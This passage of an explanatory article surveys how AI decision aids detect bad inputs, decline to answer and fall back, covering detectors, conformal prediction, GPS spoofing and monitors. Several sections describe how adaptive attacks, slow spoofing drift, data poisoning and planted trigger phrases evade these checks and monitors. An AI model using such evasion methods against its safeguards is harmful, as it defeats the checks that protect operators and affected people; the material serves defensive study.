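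To find out how much of the problem lies in the features themselves, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Real detectors don't have this advantage, because nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will be. Even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on the hardest comparison was below 0.95. A more complex classifier might have done better, so this score isn't a strict upper limit.

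The rest of the error came largely from features that were irrelevant to the comparison. In four networks, keeping only the most useful combinations of features improved the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But in the network examined more closely, the selection that worked best for one kind of unfamiliar picture worsened detection of other kinds.

A distance score measures whether an input has unusual features, and a confidence score measures how sure the model is about which known class to choose. One criticism of detectors that use these scores is that neither score measures whether the input came from a different source than the training data. A model can be unsure about a familiar picture because it contains several objects, and it can label an unfamiliar object confidently. Across 14 image models, detectors that used logits or confidence accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar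 pictures on average when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

Training a network on examples of unfamiliar objects only partly solves the problem. Li and colleagues added a third class, "other", to a network that had the classes "keyboard" and "porcupine", and trained it on pictures of cups and skyscrapers. The network then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines. Training a different network to be unsure about a large outside set of pictures improved detection of most new kinds of object, but reduced accuracy on altered pictures of known objects by more than 10%. This is a serious drawback for a decision aid, which should still recognise a launcher in light fog.

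A generative model, which learns how common each possible input is, seems better suited to the task. But rarity alone doesn't show where an input came from. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid x)}{P(\text{familiar} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})} \times \frac{P(\text{unfamiliar})}{P(\text{familiar})},$$

and a generative model trained on familiar data estimates only $p(x \mid \text{familiar})$. Li and colleagues use an example in which familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones follow the same curve around 2. A perfect model of the familiar values treats −1.5 as more suspicious than 1, because it is rarer. Yet a value of 1 is equally common in both groups, while −1.5 is about 150 times more common among the familiar values.

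Theory supports some of this pessimism. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves that in some settings no algorithm can learn from familiar data to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably. This might happen if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, since the same picture could then belong to either group. The paper adds that some conditions of its impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. For example, an aid that sorts X-rays would face a much easier task than the theorems assume if it received a photograph of a cow.

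*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) turns several of the negative results into positive ones by relaxing the definition of learnability. Roughly, the strict definition requires a single number of training examples to be enough in every case the theory covers, while the relaxed one lets that number depend on the case. The relaxed results show that learning is possible, but engineers who don't know which case they face can't tell when they have enough examples.

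Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes generally improves detection. Distance scores measure how unusual an input's features are, which can still help detect unfamiliar inputs as long as those inputs usually have unusual features. The scores are therefore worth using for the kinds of bad input on which engineers have tested them, but a good result on one kind is weak evidence that they will work on another.

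### Whether the answer survives small changes

A detector can also alter the input slightly and check whether the answer stays the same. Kalita and Singh did this with six mild changes: a two-degree rotation, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, a little noise, a little blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is the average of the share of changes that leave the answer the same and 1 minus the average shift in confidence. If five of the six altered pictures are still classified as "launcher" and the confidence shifts by 0.12 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.88)/2, or about 0.86.

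On ordinary pictures this was worse than doing nothing special. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, the consistency score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for plain confidence, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the two largest logits and $\Delta$ the list of changes in all the logits. The answer can flip only if

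$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert,$$

where $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is the length of that list, treated as a vector. With logits of 4.0 for "launcher" and 1.5 for "lorry", the gap is 2.5, so the logits have to move by at least 1.8 before the answer flips. Among pictures with similar gaps, the mild changes moved the logits of rightly and wrongly classified pictures by almost the same amount. A flip therefore mostly showed that the gap was small, which the confidence score already showed.

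Consistency was more useful when something had distorted the confidence score. This table gives the AUROC for distinguishing ordinary pictures from bad ones, using 14 small networks trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles. The attacks were standard PGD at three perturbation budgets.

| Check | Attack, 2/255 | Attack, 4/255 | Attack, 8/255 | House numbers | 100 other kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
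| Plain confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Consistency | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 | 0.889 | 0.801 |
| Feature displacement | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 | 0.768 | 0.811 |

Feature displacement measures how far the six changes move a picture's features, whether or not the answer flips. No single check worked well in every case. Feature displacement was the best check for attacks but the worst for house numbers. Plain confidence was among the best for unfamiliar objects but useless for attacks.

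With an AUROC of 0.023, reversing the detector to flag unusually high confidence would give an AUROC of 0.977. This would still be a poor defence, because it would flag many of the aid's clearest correct answers and an attacker could avoid it by raising the confidence only to a normal level.

Added noise also distorts confidence. On noisy pictures, consistency ranked errors better than the logit gap did, by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Blurring the picture was the most effective single change because it removes some of the noise, so an answer that depended on the noise tends to change. On pictures that were already blurred, consistency did worse than the logit gap. A detector that Kalita and Singh trained to combine consistency with confidence improved on noisy pictures only if its training had included similar noisy pictures.

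An answer can also be stable and wrong. The researchers trained a network on ten classes after removing 98% of the bird and cat pictures. It recognised only 9% of birds and cats, yet its answers for them stayed the same under 82% of the small changes.

Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, alter the model instead of the input, measuring how much the probabilities learned by a simple classifier could change before its answer for a particular case changed. On tables of medical, financial and other records, neither this measure nor ordinary uncertainty was consistently better at finding errors. Ranking cases by a weighted mix of the two was best or close to best on most datasets, but the gains were usually small.

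If a decision aid gives the same answer with and without an image, it may not have used the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues built their mirage probes on this idea. They rephrased each question four times and asked every version with and without the image. They labelled a response as a mirage if both answers were the same and had similar wording, and as a non-mirage if the model objected when the image was missing. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the model's internal activations.

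On radiology questions, probes that read only the activations with the image were right 75% of the time for one open model and 72% for a second, larger one, where guessing would give 50%. Probes that used the difference between the activations with and without the image were right 97% and 96% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the difference probes for the larger model were right 79% and 76% of the time.

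The highest figures may be inflated, because the labels also came from comparing runs with and without the image. The labels are imprecise, since a model may read an image correctly and give the same answer it would have guessed without it. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are heuristic and that the probes show correlation, not causation. The method needs access to a model's internals, but it addresses a case that ordinary software can't check, in which the model received the image but ignored it.

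### Attackers who know about the detector

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten of the proposed detectors they examined. Many failed even against an attacker who didn't know which defence was in use. They concluded that adversarial examples don't inherently differ from natural pictures in the ways other researchers had believed.

Kalita and Singh tested their own detector against an adaptive attack on four of the networks. The attack aimed to change the answer and keep the new answer stable under the six small changes, with a weight setting the emphasis on stability.

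| Weight on stability | Answers changed, 4/255 | Detection AUROC, 4/255 | Answers changed, 8/255 | Detection AUROC, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 9% | 0.05 |

With the highest weight, the attacked pictures were more stable than ordinary ones, so the detector did worse than chance. But over 90% of those attacks failed to change the answer. The middle row is more worrying, because most attacks succeeded and detection was weak. Successful attacks still tended to be less stable than failed ones, so the check made the attacker's task harder. The team tried only one form of adaptive attack, reported no adaptive attack on feature displacement, and did not claim that the detector is robust.

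Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that robust detection and robust classification are closely linked. Suppose a detector labels the original picture of a launcher correctly and, for any version with each pixel value changed by at most 8/255, either answers "launcher" or raises an alarm. Tramèr uses this detector to build a classifier that always answers correctly if the attacker can change each pixel value by at most 4/255.

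If the detector accepts the attacked picture, the classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector raises an alarm, the classifier searches the pictures within 4/255 of the attacked one until it finds one that the detector accepts. One must exist because the original picture is within that distance. The picture it finds is at most 4/255 from the attacked picture, which is at most 4/255 from the original, so it is within 8/255 of the original and the detector must have labelled it "launcher".

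Nobody could run this search in practice, because there are far too many pictures to check. Tramèr replies that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power, and his construction needs no extra data. A claim to have built a very robust detector should therefore be as surprising as a claim to have built a very robust classifier.

He used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One detector's claimed accuracy of 75% under attacks of a certain size implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under attacks half as large, where the best known result was 30%. Most of the detectors hadn't been tested against adaptive attacks. The comparison uses the best classifiers of the time, so the exact gaps are out of date, but a simple statistical test is still unlikely to have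 closed a gap that large.

Letting a system raise an alarm roughly doubles the change it can withstand. The theorem also works in reverse, so a classifier that withstands changes of 4/255 can be turned into a detector that withstands 8/255, though that detector may also be too slow to use. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this closely. One classifier was provably right on 39% of pictures at 4/255, and one detector handled 37% at 8/255. The theorem does not apply to forged signals. It also does not cover patches, because the usual measure of their size doesn't behave like a distance.

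### Comparing independent sources

A well-made synthetic picture of a launcher can pass every check described so far. Its features can be typical, and the aid can give a confident answer that stays the same when the picture is blurred or rotated. To detect the forgery, the aid needs evidence that the forger didn't control.

Satellite navigation offers a simple case. An aircraft's inertial system needs no outside signals, but its errors build up. Suppose its position drifts by up to 0.5 m per second and GPS is normally accurate to 10 m. One minute after the two last agreed, they should differ by no more than

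$$0.5 \times 60 + 10 = 40 \text{ m}.$$

If a forged signal moves the GPS position 5 km from the inertial system's estimate, the difference is far above this limit and the aid should raise an alarm. A physical plausibility check would catch the same jump without an inertial system, because an aircraft that moved 5 km in one second would be flying about 20 times as fast as an airliner.

A forger can beat both checks by shifting the false position slowly. If it drifts from the true position at 0.4 m per second, it is off by 1,440 m after an hour, while the permitted difference has grown to 1,810 m. Resetting the inertial system to the GPS position would make this worse, because it would copy the false position into the system used to detect it. A distance reading from a ground radio beacon, accurate to a few hundred metres, would reveal the error because the reading's errors don't build up over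 time.

Sources used to check each other have to fail independently. If a forger can fool each of two independent sources 10% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time. If the same forged signal fools both, both are wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement makes the error look more credible. A ship's position broadcast usually repeats the ship's GPS reading, so agreement between the two is not evidence that either is right.

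Designers also shouldn't leave the comparison to the language model that writes the answer. Models in the earlier test with mismatched video, sound and text stayed highly confident even when all three were wrong for the question. Ordinary software can compare positions, times and patient numbers by a fixed rule and raise an alarm before the model starts to write. Comparing a paragraph with a picture this way is harder because a model first has to extract the claims from both.

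### Checking where the data came from

Authentication checks whether the data came from the claimed sender and whether anyone changed them on the way. It can therefore detect a forgery without a second measurement, even if the forged content is plausible.

Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, includes authentication in its open signal. A satellite uses a secret key to calculate a short tag from its navigation data, and broadcasts the tag with the data. It reveals the key about half a minute later. The receiver then recalculates the tag and checks that it matches the one it received. Receivers accept only tags that arrived before the key's release, so nobody can use the published key to forge the earlier message.

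The receiver also has to check that the key is genuine. It puts each new key through a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, and a genuine key produces the previous one. The receiver can trace the keys back to a starting key that carries the operator's digital signature. A forger who has seen all the earlier keys still can't work out the next one.

This protects the navigation data but not the signal's arrival time, and a receiver needs both to calculate its position. An attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay, so that the tags still match but the position is wrong. The GPS re-radiators mentioned earlier caused false warnings in much the same way. The receiver also needs a roughly correct clock of its own, or it might accept a message after the key has become public.

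Content provenance applies similar ideas to pictures and documents. A camera calculates a hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a private key stored in the device. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. C2PA, an industry standard for content provenance, can also record later edits. If the operator of a reconnaissance satellite signs every picture at the source, an aid can reject a synthetic picture that someone inserts into the channel, however realistic it looks.

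A missing signature is little reason to distrust open-source material, because many cameras don't sign their pictures and many websites remove the signature when they process an upload. A valid signature doesn't prove that the content is what it appears to be, since a photograph of an inflatable decoy launcher can be signed, and so can a false report. A signed date can reveal that a picture is old, but only if the aid checks the date. Authentication therefore works best against forged channels, while detecting decoys and planted falsehoods requires independent evidence about the scene.

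### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if bad inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is spoofed, and a detector catches 90% of spoofed inputs but also flags 5% of genuine ones. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are spoofed and 99,900 are genuine. The detector raises 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.8\%.$$

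This detector is very good by the standards of published tests. If the suspicion scores of genuine and spoofed inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.98, higher than any result in the table of Kalita and Singh's checks. For half of its alarms to be real at the same catch rate, it would have to flag no more than about 0.09% of genuine inputs. Its AUROC doesn't show whether it can do that, because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds.

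Requiring two checks to agree helps if their errors are independent. Two such checks with the same rates would together catch 81 of the 100 spoofed inputs and flag about 250 genuine ones, so roughly a quarter of the alarms would be real. However, 19 spoofed inputs would get through instead of 10. The benefit is smaller if thick cloud sets off both checks at once.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on where the aid is used. Thai Airways counted spoofing on about 18% of its flights in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, about 80% of the original detector's alarms would be real. An operator who learned on routes with little spoofing that alarms are almost always false would be badly prepared for a flight over Yangon, where the same alarm would probably be real.

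## Declining to answer and falling back

An aid can decline to answer and hand over to a fallback when an input sets off an alarm or confidence is low. But many alarms are false and many low-confidence answers would have been right, so declining also discards correct answers. Designers therefore need a rule for when to decline and a plan for what happens next.

### When declining is cheaper

The standard rule comes from C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining costs $c$. If the aid's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering costs $1-p$ on average, so it is cheaper than declining only when

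$$p > 1 - c.$$

With $c = 0.1$, the aid should answer only when its confidence is above 90%. Kalai and colleagues used the same calculation to set penalties for benchmarks.

Some mistakes are worse than others. In the general form given in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), the aid declines when the expected loss from its answer is at least $c$. Suppose calling a launcher a lorry has a loss of 5. If the aid gives "lorry" a probability of 95% and "launcher" 5%, answering "lorry" has an expected loss of $0.05 \times 5 = 0.25$. With $c = 0.1$, the aid should decline, even though it is more than 90% confident.

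*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow assumed the probabilities were known exactly. Later work found that his rule performs badly when the estimates are far off. Suppose declining carries a loss of $c = 0.1$, a wrong answer carries a loss of 1, and an aid reports 99% confidence on damaged pictures but is right on only 70% of them. It answers every time, so its average loss is 0.3, compared with 0.1 if it declined.

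A wrong confidence score does no harm if it is on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that when the penalty for declining is $c = 0.2$, the aid should answer whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The harm from overconfidence therefore depends on that penalty. An aid that reports 99% and is right 85% of the time is correct to answer at $c = 0.2$, but at $c = 0.1$ it answers when it should decline.

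### Choosing a threshold from measured errors

Engineers can measure how an aid performs at different thresholds instead of treating its scores as probabilities. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the answers the aid gives (the risk) against the share of inputs it answers (the coverage).

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, measured this for two simple text classifiers. One predicted which Telegram messages about war would be forwarded heavily, and the other predicted which Reddit posts about climate would be popular. Both were trained on data from an early period and tested on later ones. The team estimated each answer's chance of being wrong, without using the correct labels, and let the classifiers answer only the cases where that chance was lowest. The last two columns of this table give the Telegram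 classifier's total penalty for mistakes and for declining to answer.

| Share answered | Risk, Telegram | Risk, Reddit | Average cost, $c = 0.1$ | Average cost, $c = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.290 | 0.290 |
| 70% | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.191 | 0.281 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.145 | 0.295 |
| 0% | – | – | 0.100 | 0.400 |

If the penalty for declining is 0.4, the best of these options is to answer 70% of the messages. If it is 0.1, the classifier is not worth using at any of these settings, because declining every message gives a lower total penalty. Shakhovska and colleagues report in their summary that the method cuts error by 28%, which matches the Reddit result when the classifier declines half of all posts. On Telegram, the classifier would have been right about 61% of the messages in the half it declined.

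A risk-coverage curve, like calibration, is specific to the population of inputs on which it was measured. After Galil and El-Yaniv's attack on confidence scores, nearly all of the most confident 20% of answers were wrong, so a stricter confidence threshold would have raised the error rate among accepted answers.

### A guarantee that depends on exchangeable data

With conformal prediction, the aid returns a set of possible answers. Unlike a threshold alone, this method guarantees, under one condition, that the set contains the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time.

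Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, describe the common version, split conformal prediction. Take 99 labelled pictures that the network wasn't trained on. Give each a score for how poorly the network's output fits the true class, such as 1 minus the softmax value of that class. Sort the scores and, for a 90% guarantee, take the one in position $\lceil (99+1) \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$. Suppose this score, $q$, is 0.75. The set for a new picture $x$ then contains every class $y$ whose score $s(x,y)$ is no higher:

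$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le q\,\}.$$

Here the set contains every class with a softmax value of at least 0.25. If the values for launcher, lorry and building are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the set contains only "launcher". If they are 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, it contains "launcher" and "lorry".

The guarantee requires exchangeable data, which means that the 99 old pictures and the new one could equally well have arrived in any order. Ignoring ties, the score of the new picture's true class is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case it is at most $q$ and the set contains the true class. This holds even if the network is inaccurate, though a poor network gives larger sets.

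An aid could answer when the set contains one class and refer the case to a person when it contains more. But the 90% guarantee, like calibration, is only an average over all pictures, so it doesn't apply to the single-class answers alone. Suppose 80% of pictures get a set with one class and the other 20% get a set with all three. The sets with all three always include the right class, so the failures, which are 10% of all pictures, are all among the single-class answers, and 12.5% of those answers are wrong.

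Spoofing and attacks break the condition, because someone chose the new input to get a particular result. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) describes an attack on an ordinary network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Very small changes to the photographs quickly reduced the share of conformal sets that contained the right class to nearly zero. If an attack gives "lorry" a softmax value of 0.99, the conformal set contains only "lorry", and an aid that refers only cases with several possible classes won't refer this one.

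Gradual change does less damage. In Shakhovska and colleagues' Telegram data, the share of sets that contained the right answer fell from 93% in January to 82% in May, against a target of 90%. On Reddit, it fell from 94% in 2019 to 85% in 2023. On one standard text dataset, it dropped by 45 percentage points for the texts least like the training data.

The guarantee can also fail when language models are shown each other's answers. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested four models by showing them wrong answers from peers. Two of the models, Gemma and Qwen, were similarly confident at first, but Gemma changed 16% of its answers and Qwen changed 76%. Calibrating each model separately did not restore the guarantee. An aid that combines several models' answers would therefore have to be calibrated with the models influencing each other as they would in use.

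### What the robust versions recover

Robust conformal prediction enlarges the sets to allow for an attack. It needs a limit on how far the attacker can change the input, and a proven bound on how much such a change can move the score. Suppose no permitted change can move any score by more than 0.15. The set must then contain every class with a score of up to $0.75 + 0.15 = 0.90$, which means a softmax value of at least 0.10. The picture with values of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 still gets one class, but the picture with 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12 now gets all three possible classes.

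Massena and colleagues used networks built so that their outputs can't change quickly as the input changes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, their robust prediction sets contained 111 classes on average and included the right one 97.4% of the time, against a target of 90%. An earlier method returned all 1,000 classes for every picture and took about 8 seconds per picture, compared with 0.012 seconds for theirs.

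A set of 111 classes rules out most of ImageNet's classes but still leaves an analyst with a long list. The guarantee also covers only tiny changes. Massena and colleagues limited the length of the change, measured across all pixel values together, to 0.02. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that allows a change of about five brightness steps in a single value, or about one seventy-fifth of a step in each of 150,000 values. The attack in the earlier linear example, which moved every value by 0.005, is almost 100 times as long.

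Another approach is to answer only when no permitted change to the input could alter the answer. Randomised smoothing checks this by adding random noise to a picture many times and counting how often each answer appears. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that this method certified 70% of ImageNet pictures against changes of length up to 0.14, using 2,000 passes through the network per picture. A certified answer is stable but can still be wrong. Only 56% of all pictures were both certified and correctly classified, so about one in five certified answers was wrong.

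One proposed check is faster, needing only one pass once the network has chosen its answer. The trade-off is a small risk that an attack changes the answer and still passes the check, which is limited to 5% over many inputs. The measured rate was 2.3%. The faster check certified 56% of pictures on its own. When a slower check handled the pictures it rejected, the share rose to 72%, at an average of 829 passes. Because the 5% limit is an average over all inputs, an attacker who can pick the most vulnerable pictures may succeed more often.

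These methods cover small changes to an otherwise ordinary input, and Zargarbashi and Bojchevski acknowledge that such robustness is not yet linked to distribution shift. Methods for distribution shift also produce larger sets. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), a version that allowed for a calibration set that doesn't quite match the true distribution produced sets containing all 1,000 ImageNet classes in 6% of trials. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives larger sets to less reliable inputs. On a mixture of clean and artificially damaged photographs, every method it compared kept average coverage at 90%, but the paper's new methods did better on the unreliable pictures.

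*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) avoids larger safety margins in network security. Its method calculates the score only from traffic features that the attacker can't change, so an attack doesn't change the score. The guarantee then holds exactly, provided the designers have identified those features correctly. A forged satellite picture may have no such features, because the forger controls every pixel.

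### What takes over when the aid declines

In the Simplex pattern, a common design in control engineering, a complex system runs under normal conditions, and a monitor switches to a simple system that engineers have been able to verify when necessary. The monitor has to switch while the simple system can still keep things safe. A car at 60 km/h covers 16.7 m per second and needed 20 m to brake in the earlier lidar tests. If the monitor takes half a second to react, it has to start reacting when an obstacle is still at least 28 m away.

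The simple system also needs inputs that the fault or attack hasn't affected, because simple rules can fail on false data too, as the Autoware tests showed.

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for a language-model agent that schedules engine maintenance. A separate model estimates from sensor data how many more cycles an engine will last, and the monitor checks whether each estimate is physically possible. An engine's remaining life can't rise, and it can't fall by more than one cycle per cycle. If the monitor accepted an estimate of 60 cycles, the estimate ten cycles later should be about 50. An estimate of 90 would mean that the remaining life had risen, and an estimate of 20 would mean that it had fallen by 40 cycles in ten. A check that only required estimates to be between 0 and 125 would miss both errors.

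When an estimate fails the check, the monitor refers the case to a person before the agent starts to plan. On NASA's turbofan data, this cut the share of healthy-engine readings on which an attacker could change the decision unnoticed from 52.9% to 4.6%. For failing engines, the share on which an attacker could hide the problem fell from 15.1% to zero. The monitor also referred 2.7% of clean readings. Injected text can still corrupt other parts of a work order if it leaves the urgency unchanged.

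Using the last trusted value as a reference can cause false alarms. Arunkumar and colleagues' monitor doesn't add rejected estimates to its history, so if an engine's condition really has changed, the monitor compares the next estimates with old values and may reject them too. When the team calibrated the monitor on single readings with a target of referring 5% of clean ones, it referred 14%. Calibrating on whole engine histories solved this, but a 5% target requires at least 19 histories, and the limit holds on average across engines, not for each one.

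If the aid has several sources, it can fall back on those that still work. Shakhovska and colleagues tested this by damaging one source at a time and comparing three ways to combine the sources. When the text of Reddit posts was damaged, simple averaging had an error rate of 0.45, and weighting each source by its confidence did no better, because confidence in the damaged source stayed high. Weighting sources partly by how far their data had drifted from normal reduced the error rate to 0.31. In a test with speech, sound and video, this method reduced the error rate from 0.51 to 0.43 when the speech was damaged, which is still poor. None of the methods worked when the only good source failed, and Shakhovska and colleagues recommend that the aid then decline to answer.

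### Navigation after a false GPS signal

If an aircraft's navigation aid detects a forged GPS signal because the GPS position has jumped away from the inertial one, the aircraft should stop using GPS entirely, including for its clock, its terrain warnings and the position it broadcasts to others.

The aid then needs a position to start from. The last GPS position before the alarm is risky, since the forger may have been shifting it slowly for some time. A position from a ground radio beacon is safer because it doesn't depend on GPS. Suppose the aircraft got one 20 minutes ago, accurate to 200 m, and the inertial system has tracked its movement since then without any GPS corrections. If the inertial system drifts by up to 0.5 m per second, the position could now be wrong by

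$$200 + 0.5 \times 1{,}200 = 800 \text{ m}.$$

The tasks the aid can still do depend on how much error each one allows. In this invented case, the limit is 3,700 m (about two nautical miles) in cruise and 550 m on approach to an airport.

| Time since the beacon reading | Largest error | Guide the cruise? | Guide the approach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 500 m | Yes | Yes |
| 20 minutes | 800 m | Yes | No |
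| 2 hours | 3,800 m | No | No |

The aid can therefore continue in a reduced mode. It can guide the cruise for about another hour and a half, but an approach requires a beacon reading less than 12 minutes old. Without one, the aid should tell the crew that it can't guide the approach, so that they can use a ground-based landing system or ask air traffic control for help.

The terrain warning also has to allow for the error. It could use the highest ground within 800 m of the estimated position instead of the ground height at that one point. This would cause more false warnings near mountains but not over flat country. The crew would also still have the older type of ground warning, which uses a radio altimeter to measure the height above the ground directly below. It doesn't need a GPS position, but it can't detect a mountain ahead.

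The aid shouldn't return to GPS just because the signal looks normal again, or a forger could make it use false positions again by pausing for a few seconds. A safer rule would require GPS to match a new beacon reading and to match the inertial system for several minutes. The crew would also need to check the terrain warning, since the effects of spoofing can outlast the forged signal.

### The costs of declining

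Aids that decline more often also decline more good inputs, as happened when Ahmed and colleagues used training to reduce mirages. The people who handle declined cases have limited time, and even a modest rise in referrals can overload them.

Suppose an aid processes 2,000 cases a day and refers 4% of them, or 80, to reviewers who can handle 100 a day. If a week of bad weather raises the referral rate to 10%, the reviewers get 200 cases a day, and after five days 500 are waiting. A new referral then waits five days for a decision. This raises $c$ in Chow's rule for every case, because declining now also means a delay.

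When reviewers are busy, it is safer to keep the confidence threshold fixed, put the cases with the most serious consequences first and limit how many referrals any one source can cause. Lowering the threshold so that the aid answers more cases itself could let an attacker fill the queue with doubtful inputs, wait for the threshold to drop, then send the input they want the aid to get wrong.

Attackers may also want to trigger the fallback, which is why Arunkumar and colleagues count forced abstention as an attacker's second goal. According to *Confidential Guardian* (2025), earlier research showed that attackers can prepare this in advance by poisoning the training data, which can make a model send many ordinary inputs to its fallback.

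A fallback still limits the damage. An aircraft that stops using a forged GPS signal loses satellite navigation, as it would if someone jammed the signal, but it no longer follows a false position. An attacker who triggers the fallback can only reduce performance to the fallback's level. That gains the attacker little if the fallback is another good sensor, but may be worthwhile if it is a queue with a five-day wait.

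*When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) proves that a decision-maker facing people who manipulate their inputs is never worse off for having the option to decline, whatever the penalty for declining, as long as it uses the option optimally. This makes sense because the decision-maker can still choose never to decline. But using the option optimally requires anticipating how the other side will respond, which is hard for an aid facing an unknown attacker.

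The aid's owner can also misuse abstention. *Confidential Guardian* describes an institution that deliberately lowers a model's confidence for certain groups, then uses that low confidence to justify denying them service. Someone who sees only the refusals can't easily tell whether the model's uncertainty is real, so the paper proposes cryptographic safeguards against this misuse.

### The competence envelope

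Shakhovska and colleagues (August 2026) argue that a fallback should respond to changes in a model's reasons as well as in its predictions. Their "competence envelope" is the range of operating conditions in which both remain reliable. Outside that range, the system should decline to answer, refer the case to a person or switch to a simpler model.

Their main argument is a theorem about what tests can miss. Suppose two aids are identical, except that one gives a weight of 8 to a phrase that never occurs in the test data. They give the same answers with the same confidence in every test, so their accuracy, calibration and conformal sets are identical. If an attacker adds the phrase to a report, that aid's "launcher" logit rises by 8 relative to the other logit. Confidence of 12% in "launcher", a gap of −2 between the logits, becomes 99.8%, a gap of 6. In an example the team constructed, the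 normal model was right 82% of the time after such a change and the compromised one 41%.

The theorem is sound, but it shows only that tests can't reveal what a model does with inputs the tests don't contain. It doesn't show that real models often hide such weights, and the paper acknowledges this. The theorem also doesn't cover detectors that examine inputs while the aid is in use.

The team monitors how strongly each input feature affects a model's output and compares this profile with an earlier reference profile. A distance of 0 between the two profiles means the features have the same relative influence in both. A model is inside the envelope if the distance is at most 0.20 and its conformal sets contain the right answer at least 88% of the time.

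The two measures respond to different problems. On the Telegram data, the accuracy of the conformal sets fell as the months passed but hardly depended on the amount of training data. The profile distance rose from 0.13 to 0.33 when the training set was reduced from 4,000 messages to 300, but it hardly changed over time.

The results for poisoning are less convincing. The team planted a rare word in the training messages for one class, and at the strongest setting the attacker could get 88% of other messages misclassified, up from 28%. Accuracy on validation data rose from 73% to 89%, so the poisoned model looked better on ordinary tests. The profile distance also rose, from 0.10 to 0.18, and Shakhovska and colleagues present this as a warning that the other measures did not give. But 0.18 is below their limit of 0.20, so the poisoned model would have stayed inside the envelope.

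On a small language model, the check failed in the opposite way. It would have rejected a clean model, because the profile distance was at or above the limit even without an attack. It also couldn't detect a planted trigger phrase, because the team computed the profiles on texts that didn't contain the phrase. The paper reports this as a limit of the method.

The method also needs access to a model's internals, which vendors of closed models usually don't provide. It measures whether the basis for a model's answers has changed, not whether that basis was sound to begin with, so it would pass an aid that had always recognised launchers by the muddy ground around them.

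The team also combined its signals into a monitor that works without correct labels, and compared the monitor's ranking of time periods with their ranking by actual error. The rank correlation was 0.60 for Telegram and 0.90 for Reddit. The Reddit figure seems to be based on only five yearly periods. If so, the monitor's ranking differed from the actual one only by a swap of two neighbouring periods.

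A simpler check in the same paper, which grades the input data without examining the model's reasons, may be easier to use. Shakhovska and colleagues reanalysed satellite radar data on 17 bridges near Kyiv. A fixed threshold labelled ten of them as damaged. For two of the ten, the data from before the fighting were too unreliable for a comparison, so the procedure referred those two bridges for inspection. The sample is very small, and the paper presents it as an illustration.

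### Rules and guidance

Current rules call for robustness and fallback plans but let developers set the thresholds. In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an updated taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, a voluntary document that mainly gives developers common names for attacks and defences. It sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goal, such as making a system unavailable or corrupting its outputs. Flooding an aid with inputs that force it to decline is an attack on availability, while getting it to call a launcher a lorry is an attack on integrity. A developer who tests only for changed answers will therefore miss attacks on availability.

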